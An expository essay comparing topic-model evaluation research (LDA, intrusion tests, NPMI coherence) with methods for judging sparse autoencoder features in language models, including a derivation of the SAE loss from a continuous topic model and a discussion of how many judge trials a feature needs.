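# What topic-model stability research teaches about judging sparse autoencoder features

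## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and what they have in common

A topic model is a statistical method for finding recurring themes in a collection of texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to find recurring directions in that activity. Both methods are unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies the themes or directions in advance and there are no correct answers to check the results against. Both also start from random numbers, so a second run on the same data usually gives a somewhat different result.

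Topic models became common after 2003 and SAEs for language models only around 2023, so topic-model researchers have had about twenty years longer to learn which checks on an unsupervised result to trust. How much of that experience applies to SAEs depends on how similar the underlying methods are. The two are closely related, with a few important differences.

### How a topic model works

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over words. Every word in the vocabulary has some probability under every topic, and a genetics topic gives high probabilities to words like "gene" and "DNA". A document is a mixture of topics in certain proportions. *Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012) gives the example of a magazine article on how many genes an organism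 needs to survive, which mixes genetics, evolutionary biology and data analysis.

Shrunk to a vocabulary of six words, with invented probabilities, those three topics might look like this:

| Topic | gene | genome | species | ancestor | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evolution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Data analysis | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

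LDA assumes that documents arise by a simple random recipe. For each document, draw a set of topic shares $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. Then, for each word position, pick a topic according to the shares and pick a word from that topic. Word order plays no part. The chance of seeing word $w$ at any position is

$$p(w \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \, p(w \mid \text{topic } k).$$

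Suppose the article is 50% genetics, 20% evolution and 30% data analysis. The chance that any given word is "gene" is then $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.27$, so a hundred-word article should contain "gene" about 27 times.

Fitting the model means running this recipe backwards. The algorithm infers the table of topics and each document's topic shares from the word counts alone. The analyst has to choose the number of topics, $K$, which Blei and colleagues treat as known and fixed. They used 100 topics for 16,000 Associated Press news stories. Blei used 100 for 17,000 articles from *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*.

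An exact solution is infeasible because it would require a sum over every possible assignment of words to topics. Gibbs sampling is a common approximation, and *Identifying biological concepts from a protein-related corpus with a probabilistic topic model* describes its steps in a biomedical application. The sampler first assigns a random topic to every word in the corpus. It then goes through the words one at a time, redrawing each word's topic based on the current topics of all the others, and repeats this until the process converges. Words that often appear in the same documents gradually collect under the same topic.

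The random start can affect the result. Blei and colleagues used a different fitting method, but they also warn of local maxima, solutions that no small change can improve even though a better one exists. To avoid the worst of these, they started each topic from five documents. Analysts also typically look at very few of the possible answers. Blei notes that in practice people often keep just one sample.

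A topic model produces lists of words, and a person names them. In the 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues labeled one news topic "Education". Its top words are "school", "students", "schools", "education" and "teachers", but further down the fifteen-word list are "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian political leaders of the late 1980s, "Manigat" and "Namphy". The label fits most of the list, but a reader who saw only the label would not know about the Haitian words.

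### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation vector for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, each vector has 512 entries.

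Reading these entries one by one had not worked well, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cunningham and colleagues build on an explanation called superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another, but the interference stays tolerable if only a few concepts are active at once.

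An SAE tries to recover those directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the usual form as follows. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder uses $z$ to rebuild $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

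ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one feature. Its value is how strongly the feature fires on this input, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction. The rebuilt vector is thus a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

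The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations. It pushes the SAE to reconstruct each vector with little total activation, which in practice means using few features.

To see what the penalty does, suppose a dictionary in two dimensions contains three directions of length one: east, north and north-east. The point one step east and one step north can be written as east plus north, with a penalty of 2, or as north-east alone, with a penalty of about 1.41. Both rebuild the point perfectly, so the loss favours north-east alone. That is the right choice if north-east is a concept of its own but the wrong one if the network was combining two concepts that often occur together, and the loss is the same in both cases.

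An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number of features active on one input. The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, and it also shrinks every activation toward zero. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This lets the researcher choose L0 directly. They used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of GPT-4. About 7 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they had stopped firing.

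Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. Cunningham and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the network has its own unknown directions and seeking a dictionary in which each of them has a learned feature pointing nearly the same way. Some features do look like this. One fires almost only on apostrophes, and removing it from the network mainly lowers the predicted probability that an "s" comes next. Others are less tidy. Of the first five features in one of their dictionaries, one was described as "the number '5'", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns.

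A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on its training objective without finding any structure in the data. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible vector, though such an SAE would be useless.

### Deriving the SAE loss from a topic model

Topic models and SAEs both describe each item as a mixture of a few components from a shared set, and both learn the components and the mixtures together. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, ICML 2026) goes beyond this similarity and derives the SAE loss from a modified LDA.

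Their continuous topic model produces vectors where LDA produces words. To generate one vector $x$, draw topic shares $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, as before. Draw a number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$, which takes the place of document length. For each contribution, pick a topic $k$ according to the shares, draw a direction from a Gaussian cloud around that topic's mean direction $\mu_k$, and draw a strength from a Gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. Add up all the scaled directions, plus some noise. The parts line up like this:

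| Role | LDA | Continuous topic model | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item described | word counts of a document | embedding vector | activation vector |
| Component | distribution over words | mean direction $\mu_k$ | decoder direction |
| Amount of a component | topic share | share times total strength | feature activation |
| Number of components | $K$ | $K$ | width |

Getting from here to the SAE loss takes three assumptions:

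1. *Many tiny contributions.* The mean number of contributions $\rho$ goes to infinity while the shape parameter of the Gamma distribution goes to zero, so that their product stays at a finite value $\kappa$.
2. *Fixed directions.* The Gaussian clouds shrink to points, so every contribution from topic $k$ points exactly along $\mu_k$.
3. *Independence.* Once the topic shares are known, the total strength of one topic carries no information about the total strength of another.

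If topic $k$ makes many tiny contributions, their total follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$ and some rate $\beta$. Because the contributions are independent, the sum $s$ over all topics follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$, and the topics' shares of $s$ follow a Dirichlet distribution centred on $\theta$. When $\kappa$ is large, these shares stay close to $\theta$, so $\theta$ can replace them, and the topic amounts become $z = s\theta$. Since the topic directions are fixed, the vector is $x = Wz + \text{noise}$. This is the decoder of an SAE, with the topic directions as the columns of $W$.

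It remains to ask which $z$ is most probable given $x$. By Bayes' rule it is the one that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Wz\|_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution over shares. Set $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 and both logarithmic terms vanish. The shares add up to one, so $s$ is just the sum of the entries of $z$, and what is left is

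$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - Wz\|_2^2 + \beta\|z\|_1 .$$

Multiplying this by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The sparsity penalty amounts to a prior belief that the total strength is small, and its weight increases with the assumed noise in the data.

The argument replaces the fractions with $\theta$, which requires a large $\kappa$, but its last step sets $\kappa$ to 1. At that value the fractions vary widely. With a hundred equally weighted topics, for example, a typical draw would put most of its weight on one or two of them. The result is therefore better read as a close analogy than as an identity.

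Still, a more direct argument supports much of Girrbach and Akata's account. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) follows an argument from 1990s neuroscience, in which the squared error corresponds to the log-likelihood of the data and the penalty to the log of a prior. The claim that an SAE seeks a most probable code under some prior is therefore old and fairly safe. Girrbach and Akata add the interpretation of the code as a mixture of themes, which is the weaker part of their argument. Their account of TopK is weaker still, because the exact solution would require a search over all possible sets of active features, and they treat the encoder's choice of $k$ features as an approximation to it.

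### Which assumptions hold for language models

Girrbach and Akata trained their SAEs on embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole image or a passage of one to ten sentences. Work on the internals of language models uses a vector for every token, so the "document" in the analogy becomes a single token in its context, and the assumptions have to hold at that scale.

The assumption that each concept has a fixed direction looks the most doubtful. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B's activations for concepts that vary continuously, such as ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. The activations lay along curves and curved surfaces, with neighbouring values close together. This shape also affected the model's output. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" toward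 the centre of "Thursday", the output probabilities changed smoothly. A concept of this kind has no single direction $\mu_k$. In their experiments, some SAE features responded to one stretch of a curve and others overlapped redundantly, so no single feature captured the whole concept.

The independence assumption is also weak. Girrbach and Akata call it a restriction and suggest hierarchical SAEs as a way round it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, gives an example of concepts that are not independent. "Golden retriever" is a kind of "dog", which is a kind of "animal", so the narrower concept never occurs without the broader ones. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when an SAE has fewer features than the data has underlying concepts, and the concepts are correlated, the reconstruction error pushes the SAE to blend correlated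 concepts into one feature. They consider both conditions "almost certainly true" of SAEs on language models.

The assumption of many tiny contributions is hard to test because an activation vector shows only their sums. It is a mathematical device that makes a word-like process smooth enough to suit a squared error, and it is probably the least worrying of the three assumptions.

The loss also assumes that every vector is a separate draw from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a collection of unrelated articles but false for successive tokens of one text. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation. They also found that the effective number of dimensions in use grew as a text went on, whereas a standard SAE assumes that about the same number of features are active throughout.

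An SAE can still be useful when one of its assumptions is false, just as LDA is useful even though it ignores word order, which matters. But the false assumption makes the SAE's errors predictable. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE design assumes something different about how concepts are arranged. ReLU encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need about the same number of dimensions. An SAE may distort or miss concepts that don't fit its assumptions.

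### Themes or control handles

Girrbach and Akata conclude from their derivation that SAE features are thematic components that combine to explain a vector, not separate mechanisms for steering a model. According to the conference's lay summary of *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, this explains why SAEs sometimes disappoint as "control knobs".

That conclusion goes further than the mathematics. The derivation covers what the training loss rewards, which doesn't establish whether a language model responds usefully when someone adds a learned direction to its activations. The evidence on that is mixed so far. Removing the apostrophe feature had the expected effect, and *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) fitted topic models to counts of SAE features instead of words and used the resulting topics to steer generated text. But SAEs have had weak results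 on several practical tasks, and Bhalla and colleagues offer a geometric reason. If a concept lies on a curve, pushing along one feature's straight direction moves the activation off the curve, to values the model does not normally use. "Themes" is a sensible default reading of SAE features, but it has not been shown to be the only one.

### What differs

Scale comes first. A topic model usually has tens or hundreds of topics, and one person can read them all in an afternoon. The text SAE that Girrbach and Akata trained for general use has 49,152 features. At a minute each, reading them would take about twenty working weeks, and the 16 million features of the GPT-4 SAE would take more than a century of working years. Nearly every judgement about a large SAE therefore rests on a sample or on an automatic score. (Girrbach and Akata merge features into a smaller set of topics before comparing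 their method with ordinary topic models.)

LDA and SAEs also work on different material. LDA works on words, so people can read a topic directly as a list of its most probable words. An SAE feature is a direction among hidden activations, so a person or another language model has to collect the inputs that activate it and describe what they share. Girrbach and Akata had to fit an extra table of word probabilities to their finished SAE to get word lists for its features. When a feature looks incoherent, the problem may be the feature itself or its description, a doubt that hardly arises for a topic's word list.

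LDA and SAEs also differ in their geometry. LDA has far fewer topics than words. In one of the 2003 experiments, the Associated Press collection had 23,075 distinct terms, and the model had at most 200 topics. An SAE has more features than dimensions. Those 49,152 features sit in a space of 768 dimensions, which is 64 features per dimension. A single vector therefore has infinitely many exact reconstructions, and only the sparsity requirement narrows them to one. Topic models also have competing solutions, but an SAE has much more freedom in how it can reconstruct a given vector.

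The last difference favours SAEs. Researchers can change one feature in a network and run it again, but they can't remove a theme from a corpus of newspaper articles and have the journalists write them again. Cunningham and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. They took the feature activations from a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, copied some of them into the original run, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. Changing a few SAE features brought the predictions closer than changing the same number of components from a standard statistical decomposition. Topic-model research has no equivalent experiment, so its long record of failed checks is not direct evidence about this one.

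### Four separate claims

A researcher who reports a topic or a feature as a finding may be claiming that people can interpret it, that it reappears when the model is trained again, that it corresponds to something real, or that it is useful. Researchers in both fields easily shift from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Blei observes that LDA finds interpretable topics in almost any collection of documents, and he attributes this to how the statistics of language interact with LDA's assumptions. If nearly every fit yields readable topics, their readability cannot show that a particular fit is right. Showing a topic or feature to people and checking whether they agree about it tests only whether it is readable.

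Whether a feature reappears in new runs is a separate property. Testing it requires runs with different seeds and a rule for deciding when two features count as the same. Reappearing doesn't make a result informative, since a program that grouped words by their first letter would return identical "topics" every time, and we would learn nothing about the texts from them.

The claim that a topic or feature matches something real is the hardest to check. For a topic, the real thing would be a theme that shaped the writing, and for a feature, a direction that the network uses. Researchers can compare learned features directly with the true directions only in artificial data, where they built those directions in. Such comparisons show that SAEs with similar reconstruction can differ widely in how well they recover the true directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests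 of several SAE designs on the data of SynthSAEBench. Each SAE's score measures how closely the best-matching learned feature aligned with each true one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A TopK SAE with 100 active features explained 95 per cent of the variance and scored 0.83. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, explained 89 per cent at the same setting but scored only 0.49.

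Topics and SAE features can be useful without corresponding to anything real. Blei and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they "make no epistemological claims" for their topics beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions over words. Zheng and colleagues are similarly modest about SAEs. They argue that finding topics in documents requires only that some high-level concepts lie along directions, so the known problems with SAEs matter less for their purpose. Supporting a claim of usefulness requires carrying out the task and comparing the result with that of a simpler method. This evidence may be enough for an engineer who wants to search an archive, but it isn't enough for a safety researcher who wants to know what a model is computing, because the researcher needs the feature to match something in the network.

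## Asking people whether a topic or feature makes sense

Of the four claims, readability looks the easiest to check, because you can show people a topic and ask them about it. For years, topic-model researchers mostly skipped this step. They printed a few good topics in each paper and compared models by held-out likelihood, the probability a fitted model gives to documents outside its training data. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber et al., 2009) reported the first human experiments on whether topics are as coherent as researchers had assumed.

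### Spotting the intruder

People are good at inventing links between words, so a direct question about whether a list makes sense may get a generous answer. Chang and colleagues instead hid a wrong word in the list and asked judges to find it. Their word intrusion task has three steps:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word with low probability in this topic but high probability in some other topic. The second condition stops judges from spotting the intruder just because it is rare.
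3. Shuffle the six words and ask which one does not belong.

In the list "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple" at once, because the rest are animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", no five of the words have anything in common, so judges have to guess, and a guess is right one time in six. Chang and colleagues score a topic by the share of judges who pick the planted word, and they call this score model precision.

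A second task, topic intrusion, checks the topic shares that the model gives to each document. The judge reads a document's title and first few sentences and sees four topics, each as a list of eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares in that document, and the fourth is a random topic with a low share. The judge has to throw out the one that doesn't belong. With $S$ judges, the document's score is

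$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log\theta_{\text{intruder}} - \log\theta_{\text{chosen by } s}\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the share that the model gives to a topic. The score is 0 if everyone finds the intruder. If the intruder has a share of 1 per cent and a judge throws out a topic with 30 per cent, that judge contributes $\log(0.01/0.30)$, or about −3.4. Bigger disagreements with the model therefore cost more.

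Chang and colleagues compared three models: LDA; pLSI, an older, related model that fits each document's topic shares separately, without assuming they come from a shared distribution; and the correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to occur together more often than others. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns because early judges had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. Eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, completed each set of ten tasks for 7 to 15 cents.

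LDA's topics usually did best. Judges had no trouble with a topic whose top words were "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the topic's own top words. The topic scored close to zero because model precision measures judges' agreement with the model, not with one another.

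### Why a fitting score cannot stand in for readability

The CTM usually had the best held-out likelihood, but its topics scored worst with the judges. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the average log-likelihood per word was −7.39 for the CTM and −7.43 for LDA, so the CTM gave a typical unseen word a probability of about 1 in 1,615, compared with 1 in 1,680 for LDA. Adding topics also raised the likelihood, but word intrusion scores tended to fall as the likelihood rose. On topic intrusion, scores for LDA and pLSI stayed about level as topics were added, and only the CTM's scores fell with rising likelihood.

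The downward trend is somewhat uncertain, for two reasons. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that a reliable comparison between models needs at least fifteen judges per topic, about twice as many as Chang and colleagues had. The task may also have put the CTM at a disadvantage. As Chang and colleagues point out, the CTM learns topics that go together, so an intruder from a related topic may be too hard to spot. The safer conclusion is that better likelihood does not make topics more readable and sometimes comes with less readable ones.

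Topics can become harder to read without fitting the documents any worse. Suppose we replace each of the invented genetics and data-analysis topics from the six-word table above with a blend of three parts itself and one part the other. The blended genetics topic has "gene" at 0.375, "genome" at 0.325, "data" at 0.125 and "computer" at 0.1, which is plainly harder to read. But a document that was half genetics and half data analysis is also half of each blend, with exactly the same word probabilities as before. Any mixture of the original topics with between 25 and 75 per cent genetics can be rewritten as a mixture of the blends. If all the documents fall in that range, we cannot tell from their word probabilities which pair of topics is better.

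An SAE's reconstruction error has the same weakness, since different sets of decoder directions can reconstruct the same vectors. The sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but the code with the lowest penalty may not be the one people can interpret.

Experiments on SAEs support this, though the direction of the relation is not always the same. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The settings that gave the most coherent features, according to an automatic score, also gave high reconstruction error, so the researchers capped the error and chose the most coherent setting below the cap. They also note an extreme case in which every word has its own unit, which would make the code perfectly readable but of little use for other tasks.

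In SAEs on language models, by contrast, extra width tends to improve both reconstruction and readability scores. But *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that features in wider SAEs more often fail to fire on text similar to their own activating examples. So a researcher can't tell from better reconstruction alone whether the features became easier or harder to interpret. Reconstruction error is still worth reporting, because a large error means the features leave out much of the activation, however readable they are.

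### Rating topics directly

The simpler alternative to intrusion is to show judges a topic's top words and ask for a score, usually on a three-point scale. Hoyle and colleagues ran both tasks on the same topics. They fitted three models with 50 topics each to *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, and recruited at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic for each task. D-VAE, a neural topic model, did better on intrusion, while LDA did better on ratings.

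Some individual topics from the *New York Times* show how far apart the two scores can be:

| Some of the topic's words | Average rating (out of 3) | Judges who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, board of directors | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, broker | 2.00 | 23% |
| inc, otc, qtr, nyse | 1.60 | 77% |
| city, mayor, state, governor | 2.53 | 100% |

The first two topics come from death notices and property listings. A rater who sees all ten words in order may well recognise a death notice. In the intrusion task, Hoyle and colleagues showed five of the ten words, chosen at random, plus an intruder, and "board of directors" then looks like the odd one out. The third topic is a set of abbreviations from financial reports. Many people probably don't know what they mean, which would explain the low rating, but can still see that an ordinary word doesn't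 belong.

Scores also depend on who the judges are. Judges said they knew the words more than 90 per cent of the time for LDA but only 70 per cent of the time for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's scores rose on both tasks. The same problem is likely with SAEs, since a feature for a particular error in computer code may be obvious to a programmer but seem meaningless to a crowdworker.

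In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers also rated SAE features for interpretability. Random features averaged 52.8 out of 100, and random neurons averaged 32.6. Features already identified as part of circuits for particular tasks scored higher, at 62.3 and 81.5. These ratings let us compare features with neurons, but it is hard to say what 52.8 means by itself. Intrusion tests have a natural zero point, because we know how often a random guess would be right.

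### Intruder detection for SAE features

Researchers used intrusion tests on sparse autoencoders well before the current work on language models. Subramanian and colleagues followed a design from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015). Each question showed a unit's four top words and an intruder, a word that ranked low on that unit and high on another. They tested 300 of their autoencoder's 1,000 units, asked three workers each question, and took the majority answer. Workers found the intruder 68 per cent of the time for an autoencoder trained on one set of word vectors and 75 per cent for one trained on another set. For the original vectors, the figures were 23 and 26 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

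Language model features fire on tokens in context, often on several neighbouring tokens, so a list of words is no longer enough. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) instead uses passages of 32 tokens. In each trial, the judge sees four passages that activate the feature and one intruder that activates other features but not this one, and has to pick the intruder. The tokens on which the feature fires are highlighted, and so are a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

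Paulo and Belrose also changed which examples judges see. They sorted each feature's activations by strength into deciles and drew all four activating passages in a trial from one decile. Many earlier descriptions of features relied on the strongest activations, which are usually the most coherent. Sampling by decile shows whether the weaker ones also make sense.

The study tested 56 features from four SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Human judges found the intruder in 65 per cent of trials overall and 78 per cent in the top deciles, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, did the same task and ranked the features in much the same order as people did (Spearman correlation 0.85, where 1 means identical order). The human scores were mostly higher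 than the model's.

The human judges were Paulo and Belrose. They did not see which decile a passage came from, and they shuffled the features to avoid learning each one as they went. But they knew SAEs well and had designed the task, so an ordinary reader might score below their 65 per cent. Two human judges agreed closely on a smaller set of 40 features, with a correlation of 0.87, but on only three to five trials per feature. Repeating the test with outside judges would be easy and would show how much the judges' expertise matters.

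### How many trials one feature needs

Suppose a researcher calls a feature readable if the judge finds the intruder in at least half the trials. For a meaningless feature, each trial is a guess with a one-in-five chance of success. The probability of 12 or more right answers in 24 trials is then

$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{24-k} \approx 0.001.$$

With 10 trials, the probability of getting at least half right by luck is about 0.033. That might be acceptable for one feature, but not for a whole dictionary. If all 49,152 features of an SAE were meaningless, about 1,600 would pass with 10 trials each, compared with about 48 with 24 trials each.

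So 24 trials are enough to distinguish a feature that passes this bar from noise, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. A score of 12 out of 24 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 31 to 69 per cent, and estimating accuracy to within 10 percentage points takes nearly a hundred trials. Paulo and Belrose's human judges saw 10 to 20 trials for most features, so the human score for any single feature is rough, though their average over 56 features is fairly reliable.

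These calculations also assume that trials are independent. In the 2009 study, all eight judges of a topic saw the same six words, so one badly chosen intruder could spoil all eight answers. An SAE feature usually has plenty of activating passages, so every trial can use a new set. But at 20 seconds per trial, one person would need more than three working years to complete the 24 trials for each of 49,152 features.

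### What a good score can hide

Word intrusion uses only the top five words of a topic. The "Education" topic with Haitian politicians further down its list would probably have passed easily, because its top five words are all about schools.

A second use of an SAE feature can go unnoticed in much the same way. A feature might fire on legal language nine times out of ten and on recipes the rest of the time. All four activating passages in a trial will then be legal with probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Another 29 per cent of trials will include one recipe, and the judge will have to choose between it and the intruder. Even if the judge only guesses, the feature will score about 80 per cent, which Paulo and Belrose count as very high interpretability. If recipes activate the feature weakly, drawing examples only from the strongest activations would leave them out completely.

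Paulo and Belrose found signs that what activates a feature changes with how strongly it activates. In one version of the task, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the judge should do no better than guessing, which would find the odd passage 20 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, found it 51 per cent of the time when it came from the weakest decile and the other four came from the strongest.

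Intrusion tests also don't show what a feature misses. A feature that fires on some requests for medical advice but not on others just like them can still have readable examples. Tian and colleagues measured this by giving a language model 15 activating passages for a feature, asking for 10 similar ones, and checking how often the feature fired on the new text. Of 1,347 features with high automatic scores for readability, 82 (6 per cent) fired on at most half of the new passages. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because human judges called 79 per cent of a sample of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent for real examples themselves. The 6 per cent rate covers only fairly common features that still fire on short excerpts, so it may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

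Easy intruders can also inflate scores. A passage about cooking stands out from four passages of contract law whether the feature represents contract law, law in general or formal writing, so the score doesn't distinguish between these very different features. Highlights can also give the answer away. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found that when highlights were placed randomly on the intruder in tests of a protein model, a rule based only on their positions scored 80 per cent. A harder test would highlight the intruder in the tested feature's usual pattern and take it from a closely related feature, such as one for criminal law. A judge who had noticed only the legal language would then have to guess.

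## Replacing human judges with automatic scores

Hoyle and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $2,085, including a pilot, to judge 300 topics. Developers who test hundreds of versions of a model cannot spend that much on each one, so topic-model researchers looked for a formula that would predict human judgments. SAE researchers have far more features to judge, and they use language models to judge them.

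### Scoring a topic by counting words

The most common formula is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It rests on the idea that words about the same subject appear near each other more often than chance would predict. To compute it, researchers take a large reference corpus, slide a window of about ten words along the text, and count how often each word and each pair of words falls inside the window. The score for a pair is

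$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}.$$

Suppose "gene" appears in 1 per cent of windows, "DNA" in 2 per cent, and both together in 0.2 per cent. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$ of the windows, or 0.02 per cent. They therefore appear together ten times as often as chance predicts. The top of the fraction is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and the bottom is $-\log 0.002 \approx 6.21$, which gives a score of about 0.37. Unrelated words score 0, words that only appear together score 1, and words that never appear together score −1. A topic's coherence score is usually the average over all pairs of its top words, which makes 45 pairs for a ten-word list.

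This formula gives rarer words higher scores for the same overlap. If two equally common words share half of their windows, the pair scores 0.54 when each word appears in 10 per cent of windows and 0.86 when each appears in 0.01 per cent.

### How the formula won acceptance

Researchers at first checked these scores against human judgments, as Hoyle and colleagues recount. Newman and colleagues (2010) compared automatic scores with crowdworkers' topic ratings, and Mimno and colleagues (2011) had experts rate topics from medical abstracts. Lau and colleagues (2014) found that some automatic scores, including NPMI, correlated with both human ratings and word intrusion results, most closely when averaged over all of a model's topics. Röder and colleagues (2015) then compared many variants and recommended one called $C_v$, which uses a wider window of 110 words.

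This was reasonable evidence for the models of the time, mostly LDA and its relatives. But Lau and colleagues, like Chang and colleagues, had too few judges per topic for a reliable comparison, and the strength of the match depended on which reference corpus supplied the counts.

After 2014, developers of topic models largely stopped asking people to judge topics. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed forty papers on neural topic models, which use neural networks to learn the topics. All forty reported more coherent topics than earlier models, and none included a human evaluation. Only 10 of the 36 papers that used automatic coherence scores named the reference corpus, which is needed to recompute the scores. Several counted co-occurrence over whole documents, a setting that no one had compared with human judgement for NPMI. Six cited Lau and colleagues' code, but this also left the corpus unclear,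 because the 2014 paper recommends text from the same source as the training data, while the script uses Wikipedia by default. Only five papers tuned both their own models and the competing ones.

### Automatic winners that people did not confirm

Hoyle and colleagues compared the scores with the results of their rating and intrusion tasks to find out whether the scores still worked. They tested ETM, a second neural model, along with LDA and D-VAE. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the one with the highest NPMI, as a developer would. They also added sixteen deliberately bad topics to the rating task to catch careless workers.

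D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. On Wikipedia, D-VAE's topics averaged 0.256 over their top five words, compared with 0.156 for LDA's. The human judges saw much smaller differences, and D-VAE did better on intrusion while LDA did better on ratings. Across individual topics, the correlation between automatic and human scores was mostly between 0.27 and 0.48.

A correlation of that size doesn't show how often a developer would pick the wrong model. Hoyle and colleagues estimated this by drawing two random sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150 and treating them as the output of two competing models. They compared the sets by automatic score and by human score, and repeated this a thousand times. When NPMI showed a significant difference, human scores were equivalent in 31 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the task and corpus. For $C_v$ the range was 19 to 45 per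 cent. When NPMI showed no significant difference, human scores still differed in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

Two topics show how NPMI and human judges disagreed. The list of financial abbreviations that included "otc" and "qtr" had an NPMI of 0.56 despite its low rating. The topic with "city", "mayor" and "governor" had an NPMI of only 0.09, though every judge found its intruder. Abbreviations in stock reports constantly appear side by side, which raises their NPMI. A news story can mention a mayor in one paragraph and a governor in the next, too far apart to count as appearing together within a ten-word window.

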